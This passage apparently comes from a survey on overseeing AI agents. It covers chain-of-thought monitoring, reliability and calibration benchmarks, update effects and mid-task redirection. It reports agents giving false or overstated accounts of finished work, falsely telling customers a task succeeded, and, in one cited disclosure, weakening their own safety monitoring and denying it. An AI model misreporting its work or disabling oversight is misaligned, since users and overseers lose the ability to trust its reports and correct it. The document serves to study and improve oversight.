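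The objection refutes the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it is less reassuring for a person supervising an agent. If a model mentions a hint in 10 of 100 samples, the formula gives 0.10 for $k = 1$ and about 0.84 for $k = 16$, but the user sees only one run. If the model leaves out the decisive factor, the user cannot learn it from that run's text, whether the cause is compression or something worse.

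Safety researchers have a different use for the same text. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates its argument that, because today's models reason in ordinary language, developers can watch the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down to reach the answer, so the relevant thoughts must appear in the text. Developers could lose this opportunity by changing how they reward models in training or by adopting designs in which models reason without words.

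The same paper proposes that developers track legibility and coverage with an inexpensive automated test. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

With this kind of monitoring, a developer who watches many thousands of runs may learn of a bad tendency even if only some of the texts reveal it, whereas the billing manager needs to know about the merge in her own database. Omissions can still be too frequent for a developer. Young reports that in the Anthropic work, models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The wide spread among Young's 12 models also suggests that training choices strongly affect how much a model writes down, which fits the warning about fragility.

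### Reports of finished work

A user who skips the reasoning and the log can still read the final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, one per session, and compared each claim with the agent's own records from before the report. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

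They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported an observation, credited real work to the wrong file or version, or presented a guess about a cause as established. The sample probably underrepresents errors that are hard to spot, because it includes only claims that a user challenged.

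Few of the examples involve invented work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported a production service as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A third reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to the line that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). That line appears even when the checker has found errors. In each case the tool-call log contained a real success that made the false claim look plausible.

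After a user challenged a claim, resolving the challenge took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases were much longer.

These figures come from public software projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so they may not hold for company code or other kinds of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides a second estimate, from customer service. It examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, handled requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these, they told the customer that they had succeeded, which would leave the customer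 with no reason to complain until, for example, a promised refund failed to arrive. These false reports occurred in 6% of all conversations and 36% of the failures.

False claims of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when the other party can also see the result. However, the telecoms tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani calls for more settings of this kind before anyone draws a causal conclusion.

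Agents can also misreport their own conduct. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one of them had falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Advani tested how well five models, given several sets of instructions, could check another model's work by telling false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The models acting as judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

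Those judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer results are better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports together with the agents' records. Asked simply to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. When it checked each claim against the records, using the researchers' list of common errors, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two studies set different tasks, so the improvement does not come from the newer model alone. Still, the second result shows that an automated check can catch most misreporting when it goes through a report claim by claim.

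### People looking for errors in traces

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Afterwards they skimmed summaries, relied on test results, and treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between.

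These habits saved time on the small tasks the developers were delegating when they were interviewed in the summer of 2025, but they are riskier on the longer tasks that agents now take on. Relying on plans is the weakest habit, because a plan shows only what the agent intended before it started.

Reading more carefully is slow, and much of the effort is spent on irrelevant steps. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled 96 runs in which an agent looked something up on the web. Only 25% of the steps contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling, login pages and the like. Although the runs averaged 12 steps, labelling them took about 20 hours, or more than 12 minutes per run.

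In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who had strong reason to look for errors. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company used a web agent that displayed its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong figure. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of those six users noticed.

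The second study tested whether a shorter account would help. Participants judged finished runs from one of three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. Participants also took longest with the checklist.

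In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary trace display. Another 12 people judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary display. When they correctly spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary display.

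Zhang and colleagues found much the same with a different design. Their system picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms applied, so the user can experiment with them. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. With the new system they took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct verdict, compared with 168 using source links and a step-by-step log. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 without the system.

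Both studies are too small to rule out an improvement in accuracy. They show that better displays save time and make people more confident, but neither effect is evidence that people catch more errors. A company that judged such an interface by user satisfaction would learn nothing about the errors its users still miss.

### What to summarise and what to leave open

Operators of large computer systems faced this choice before language-model agents existed. In *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, Nolan (2023) advised designers to give operators a summary, so as not to overwhelm them, but to let them drill down to every detail, including exact times. She also wanted the display to show the automation's past and intended actions in order, with the reason for each. In one of her examples, an outage at Slack, engineers missed a critical warning because the tool that managed their settings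 did not show it. Participants in the aquarium research also asked for an overview with the details one click away.

The flowchart result suggests that an overview should not start with the agent's process. Most agents summarise their process because a list of steps is easy to produce from a trace. An overview organised around results would state which requirements the agent has met, which it found to be unmet, and which it found no information about. It would also list what the agent had to assume.

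Yang and colleagues propose a similar rule for final reports. For each claim, the agent should name the file or version concerned, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports it, and anything it has not verified. One agent in their collection tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung in the real program. A faithful report would have given the test result and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

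Wherever possible, the harness should fill in these details from its own records. It can look up which version of a program is running without asking the model, and an overview assembled this way will not repeat the model's mistakes. Some entries still require judgement about what to include, and that judgement can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' system missed about 14% of the pages a person would have needed. In the checklist studies, researchers prepared the entries by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. The full log must therefore remain available, even if hardly anyone opens it.

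The most useful line in the overview for the billing manager would be the assumption that rows with the same name and address belong to the same account. She could see at once that this is false, without already suspecting a problem or reading any of the 3,000 lines. But an agent that rates itself as reliable at merging rows may not list the assumption.

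## Predictability of an agent's next actions and limits

Suppose the billing manager explains the tax rule and asks the agent to convert the copy again. She has another meeting and must decide whether to leave the agent unattended. A good display shows her what the agent has done so far, but her decision depends on what it will do next. She needs to know whether it will apply her rule to every row and whether it will wait for her before switching the live database.

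Christoffersen and Woods use "observability" to cover both what is happening now and what comes next, whereas Johnson and colleagues treat the latter separately as predictability. In their account, an agent is predictable enough if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. A washing machine without a display can meet this standard for anyone who knows its programmes. Even an agent that streams all its reasoning fails the standard if its next step surprises the people working with it.

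Predictability also differs from reliability, meaning how often an agent succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type on all three attempts. A supervisor can plan around that by never giving the agent such tasks. On 48 tasks of another type, it succeeded at least once on 54% but all three times on only 31%. The agent succeeded more often on these tasks but was harder to predict, because the outcome varied between attempts on 23% of them.

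### Prediction in both directions

The agent also has to predict what the person will do. For example, it can hold a question if the manager will be back in ten minutes, but should ask before she leaves if she will be away all day. According to *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity*, members of skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures. An agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next can't build up that experience, so it has to rely heavily on written rules.

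Language models somewhat overestimate how cooperative people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models playing the customer in 165 service tasks with 451 people doing the same. The models behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong. The study tested models only as customers, but an agent with the same expectations of people would expect the manager to have mentioned the tax rule at the start, and might take her silence to mean that there was no such rule.

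Under the theory, a partner should also signal before it reaches its limits, so that the other party has time to prepare. The ten-challenges paper gives the example of ice on an aircraft's wing. The autopilot compensates for the uneven lift without showing this, so the crew may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot can barely compensate any more, and then take over too late or unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late.

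A language-model agent can signal trouble by asking a clarifying question and announce its intentions in a plan. But a timely warning requires some way to tell that the current attempt is likely to fail.

### Consistency from run to run

If an agent's result changes when it repeats the same task, nobody can predict that result from the task alone. An average success rate hides this. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It counts a task as passed only if $k$ repeated runs all succeed. If an agent attempts each task $n$ times and succeeds $c_x$ times on task $x$, then

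$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ runs drawn from the $n$ are all successes, and the average is over tasks.

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at any task and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds in eight consecutive runs of a task is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. Another agent could have the same 90% average by always passing nine tasks in ten and always failing the tenth. It would pass 90% of tasks in all eight runs, and its users could learn which tasks to do themselves.

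*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o passed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but only 25% in all of eight runs. Newer models still show a large gap between single-run and repeated success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times with a simulated user. A program checked whether the agent had left the right records in the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but passed only 17.6% of the tasks every time.

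If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks that it could nearly always do. On the tasks that it did not always pass, it succeeded in about 36% of runs. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 48% of runs on the tasks that it did not always pass, which made up more than four-fifths of the total. The two models' average success rates differ by nine percentage points, but a user could depend on Opus 5 for far more of the work. Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated users, whose replies could also differ.

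Randomness in how a model picks its words is an obvious possible cause of an agent's inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed this randomness from three small models that operate a desktop computer. The share of tasks passed three times in a row rose by about five percentage points for two models and fell by about the same amount for the third, and all three remained inconsistent.

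Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5's three-in-a-row score rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61% to 67%. They took the missing details from the grading program, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Still, some behaviour that looks erratic evidently comes from requests with more than one reasonable reading.

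Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times and gave it a score of $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent's consistency is its average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

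Consistency was low throughout and had improved little in two years, even though average success had risen considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to do a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so a supervisor could predict that an agent would edit files and run tests, but not when. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected many models' results, though most handled faulty tools well. The two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of general research questions, cover only a small part of what agents now do.

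Long tasks make matters worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance):

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The longer Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that were inconsistent. The pattern also held within a single coding task, which suggests that the greater difficulty of longer tasks doesn't fully explain it. On that task, errors were less consistent in runs with more actions than the median than in shorter runs, although average scores were similar. Users can learn to expect systematic errors and check for them, but they can't do this for inconsistent errors, which made up a larger share on the long tasks that people would most like to leave unattended.

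### Agents' confidence in their own success

An agent could make up for some of this by warning its user which attempts are likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for this ability, and divide it into calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual results. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always reports 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user choose which results to check.

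Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested both on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
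| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates that agents made before starting work distinguished successes from failures slightly better, although the differences were too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence. In one case, an agent gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. When instructed to look for bugs instead, it found that another part of the program would still drop the new field and lowered its estimate to 25%. The fix failed. Across all the tasks, this instruction reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad solutions alike.

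Confidence estimates made during the work matter most for early warning, but they gave little warning of failure. Confidence fell during the run in 97% of Claude's cases and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. A user who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted most runs.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has clearly improved in newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination also improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research questions, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

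Training can help further. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its reported confidence matched the outcome of a multi-step household task in a text-based simulation. The average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of performance. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it still had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could decline a job it usually gets wrong, but would still be poor at giving the warning that the crew with the iced wing needed.

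### What users expect an agent to be good at

Without a dependable warning, users have to rely on their own idea of the agent. People often predict a colleague's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, but the ten-challenges paper noted that this seldom works with machines. Experiments from 2024 support the point for language models. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants who saw how a person had done on one task could predict that person's performance on another, but they did badly when predicting a language model's performance. They assumed that tasks people find hard would also be hard for the model. One participant in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) explained a change of mind by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

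People may since have become less inclined to reason this way. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI system to generate diagrams, with errors planted in 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder ones. Participants used the system less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. These results show how people react to errors, not whether they can predict where the next one will occur.

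A model's ability can vary greatly between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error that users cannot initially locate. Li and colleagues' results for different kinds of business show this variation in recent models. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Model | Retail | Car insurance | Travel booking | Bank IT support | Consulting IT and HR |
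|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81 | 66 | 50 | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 63 | 68 | 65 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 47 | 56 | 61 | 57 |
| Kimi-K3 | 82 | 51 | 62 | 41 | 52 |

Retail was the easiest for all four, so part of the variation comes from task difficulty. But difficulty alone can't explain why Opus 5 beats GPT-5.4 everywhere except in travel booking, where it trails by 18 percentage points. A shop that was happy with Opus 5 would be giving a hotel poor advice by recommending it, and neither business would have much reason to suspect this.

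Users can also misjudge how an agent will interpret a request. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people who had never used agents, some participants planned to give the agent a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Participants mostly predicted an agent's actions from what it had just done, because the interface gave them few clues beforehand.

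### Updates that change learned behaviour

What users learn about an agent may stop being true when its developer changes the model or the harness. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three separate product changes, none of which altered the model's weights. One lowered the default amount of reasoning so that the interface wouldn't appear frozen while the model was thinking. Another added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

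The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

An individual user is even less likely to notice a change. Suppose an update cuts an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, which doubles its failures. By the usual statistical standards, a user would need about 200 runs before the update and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A user can just as easily infer a change that didn't happen. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign that the provider silently changed something. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the result equally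 well.

An update can also do harm even when it makes the agent more accurate on average. Suppose a bookkeeper has learned that an agent gets invoices right and credit notes wrong, so she checks only the credit notes. A new model handles credit notes perfectly but gets a few invoices wrong. It makes fewer errors than the old one, but she now misses all of them. Bansal and colleagues described this in 2019 as a tradeoff between performance and compatibility.

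Developers cannot yet predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence helped identify newly broken answers in multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the old and new models worked better for code and harder mathematics. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare what an update may change and certify that it stayed within those limits.

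For now, users do most of the relearning. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, its *Claude 4 best practices* warned that customers who liked earlier models doing more than asked might now have to request that behavior. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, tells users to re-check a technique measured on one model before applying it to another.

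Limits that the harness enforces are easier to rely on than the model's learned habits. If the wholesaler's harness gives the agent no access to the live database, the billing manager can predict that it will not switch the database during her meeting, whichever model is running and however it behaves on that run. She needs evidence to predict how well it will merge the rows. She could keep a set of pairs whose correct treatment she knows, including some exempt accounts, and have the agent process them several times after every update.

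## Directability and changing an agent's course mid-task

While the agent converts the copy for the second time, the billing manager notices that it is leaving out closed accounts, which the auditors still need. She could stop the agent, tell it to keep the accounts, or restore them herself and let it continue. Directability is how much any of these actions would change what the agent does while it works. A text box alone doesn't provide directability, because her message has to reach the model in time to affect the conversion, and the agent has to act on it, including in the part of the copy it has already converted.

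The table lists the main forms of redirection, roughly in order of how much they ask of the agent.

| Form | What the manager might do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the run. | The harness ends the loop. The model has nothing to do. |
| Suspend | Halt the work over lunch and resume it afterwards. | The harness must keep the context, and the agent must notice anything that has changed in the meantime. |
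| Add a constraint | Tell the agent to keep closed accounts. | The agent must follow the constraint from now on and repair finished work that breaks it. |
| Revise the goal | Ask for one record per delivery address instead of one per company. | The agent must work out which finished work still serves the new goal. |
| Edit the plan | Move the comparison of bills ahead of the last merges. | The agent must follow a plan that it did not write and adjust the later steps. |
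| Take over a step | Merge the school accounts herself. | The agent must leave those accounts alone and continue with work that doesn't depend on them. |
| Hand back | Return the school accounts to the agent. | The agent must find out what she changed and build on it. |

The order is only rough, since a new constraint that affects every finished row can cause more work than a small change of goal.

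Approval requests are a different kind of control because the harness controls when they appear. This agent might never have requested approval to leave closed accounts out of the copy, because the omission looks harmless.

Directability also differs from corrigibility, which is AI safety researchers' term for a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A willing agent is still hard to direct if it misunderstands the manager's message, or doesn't receive it for twenty minutes because a script is running. And a harness can stop an agent even if its model would have tried to continue.

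Organisations also need to stop agents that none of their staff are currently working with. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Whoever gives the order does not need to know what the agent's task is and does not tell the agent what to do instead. Here the organisation directs the agent, rather than a partner, and the system covers only the top row of the table.

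### How a message reaches a working agent

Suppose the manager types "Keep the closed accounts" while the agent is running a conversion script that takes ten minutes. A typical harness holds her message until the current step ends, so the script keeps leaving out closed accounts until it finishes. The model then receives her message together with the script's output, and its next tool call might not reflect her instruction.

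Documentation for current products describes the same sequence. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, as of late November 2026, states that a message queued during tool calls goes to the model as soon as those calls finish, within the same turn. GitHub tells developers who build on its Copilot agent that the harness waits for any tool call the agent has already committed to, then inserts the message before the next request to the model. If the turn ends first, the message starts a new one. The *Steering queue* page in the manual for OpenClaw, another agent, also specifies that a message does not interrupt a running tool call.

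The wait is usually longer than the average step, because a message is most likely to arrive during a long one. If nine steps take ten seconds each and a tenth takes ten minutes, the average step lasts 69 seconds. But a message sent at a random moment has an 87% chance of arriving during the ten-minute step, and the average wait is more than four minutes.

Claude Code offers two ways round this. Pressing Ctrl+Enter delivers queued messages at once. If the agent is running a shell command (one entered at the command line), the command keeps running in the background while the agent reads the message. Pressing Esc interrupts the turn, then sends the queued messages. If the billing manager pressed Ctrl+Enter, the agent would read her instruction immediately, but the script would keep leaving out accounts unless the agent then stopped it.

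Products are also built on different assumptions about what a user who types during a run wants. In OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* (May 2026), Enter adds instructions to the current turn and Tab saves them for the next one. GitHub's developer kit holds messages for the next turn by default, whereas its command-line Copilot treats everything the user types during a task as a correction to that task. Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue* announced a switch from holding messages to delivering them at the next opportunity, so that the agent would stop wasting time on unnecessary checks. Amp advises users who find this too abrupt to begin their messages with "When done, then" instead of "Now". The model then has to infer from the wording whether the user wants to redirect the current work or add to it.

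Delivering corrections early also has risks. GitHub warns, without giving measurements, that several corrections in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. It recommends aborting the turn and starting again when the direction changes significantly.

### Undoing what the agent has already done

Correcting an agent mid-task changes only what it does next. Removing the mistaken turns from its context doesn't undo the files it has written or the requests it has sent, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

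To go back, the harness needs a checkpoint, a saved state that it can restore. Checkpoints often cover less than users might expect. Anthropic states that rewinding in Claude Code restores files that the agent edited directly, but not files that its shell commands changed. If the manager's agent had edited the conversion script and then run it from the command line, rewinding would restore the old script but leave the copy of the database damaged. OpenAI's Codex guide refers users to git, a program that records successive versions of files, but only those that someone has put under its control.

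To return an agent to an earlier point in a task, the harness has to restore the context and the files together, or the context will describe work that no longer exists. But the earlier context has no record of what went wrong, so the agent may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and files and gives the agent notes from its earlier attempts.

Restoring a checkpoint can do harm when the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the harness then returns the agent to a point before the payment. The agent's context no longer shows the payment, so the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated such double payments in existing agent frameworks. The remedy is to keep a separate record of every external action and have the harness check it after a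 restore.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo external actions, but some have a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Database engineers use this idea in the saga pattern, which splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an action that reverses it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its architecture sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Compensation works only if the reversing action exists and succeeds. A refund may fail, and a second email cannot undo a customer's having read the first.

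Agents rarely have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that can only revert a stored fact, and the ability to undo outside effects was rarer still.

Delaying the effects is safer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which the harness held external actions in a buffer and checked them before release, which reduced irreversible mistakes. Working on a copy gives the wholesaler the same advantage. If the agent cannot repair the missing accounts, the manager can discard the copy and start again from the original data, losing only time.

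### InterruptBench

Even a message that arrives promptly may not change what the agent does. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, a benchmark for this problem. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to introduce a flaw and wrote a message to fix it. The researchers checked that the agent needed the message to get the right answer. Each message is an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which corrects a mistake, or a retraction, which withdraws an unnecessary requirement.

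The agent first carried out the flawed request from start to finish. Zou and colleagues then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They measured the share of tasks that it completed within $k$ actions of the message:

$$\text{SR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $\tau_i$ is the number of actions the agent needed to complete task $i$ after the message. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent succeeded within $k$ actions and 0 otherwise.

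Success rose quickly over about the first ten actions and then levelled off. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 33% to 38%. An agent that had not used the message within ten actions rarely did so later, so more time would have helped little.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks each model eventually completed. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message.

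| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

All six models clearly used the messages. Revisions made the most difference, because an agent that keeps working on a mistaken request almost never reaches the right answer. The failures are harder to interpret because Zou and colleagues did not compare these runs with runs in which the agent had the correct request from the start. Some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of the websites rather than the interruption.

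One of their examples does show an agent failing because of how it handled the message. The task was to compare walking and driving times to a university. After the agent had entered a starting point and asked for directions, the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the route.

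A benchmark that checks only an agent's replies can miss its failure to act on a new goal. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), which tests customer-service agents, records how many turns an agent takes to acknowledge a new goal, call a relevant tool and achieve the goal. But its recovery rate counts only the acknowledgement, so an agent could score well on that measure without acting on the new goal.

When the message was an addition, the average number of actions per task changed by less than one for every model. The models' text output rose by 8% for Opus, 22% for Sonnet and 44% for Haiku, and much of Haiku's extra text came from tasks that it failed with or without the message. With retractions, Opus took eight fewer actions on average. With additions, each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message.

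Zou and colleagues also tested requests with three flaws and sent up to three messages, each correcting one flaw. Opus completed 5% of these tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral barely improved after the first message, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with three than with two. Most models improved with more messages, as expected, since each message supplied something the agent needed. Even with all three corrections, though, Opus did about ten percentage points worse than on the other set of requests, where a single message corrected everything. This fits GitHub's warning about repeated corrections, although the two sets of requests also differed in other ways.

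The researchers conclude that weaker models handle late messages less well. The evidence for this is unreliable because their table prints the same figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four times tested.

A more important limit is that InterruptBench's interruptions never invalidate earlier progress. The agent may have to change a form or search again, but it never has to reverse a purchase or repair hundreds of converted rows, so its situation is easier than the billing manager's. The six models tested date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

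### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Some models reason for several minutes before they act, and a user might want to correct them before they finish. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested such interruptions on mathematics and programming problems. They cut off a model's reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length, inserted one of three kinds of text, and let the model continue. Each kind of text led to a characteristic failure.

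- A hard interruption ended the reasoning and demanded an answer. Accuracy was generally higher the later this happened, so the unfinished reasoning was worth something. But on hard problems, models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some of them reasoned in the comments of the code. Wu and colleagues call this leakage. A user who had asked for an immediate answer would still have had to wait.
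- A request to hurry let the model continue but asked it to be quick. On easy problems this did little harm. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call panic. It happened in about 30% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts at competition mathematics when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only 5% when it came at 90%. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.
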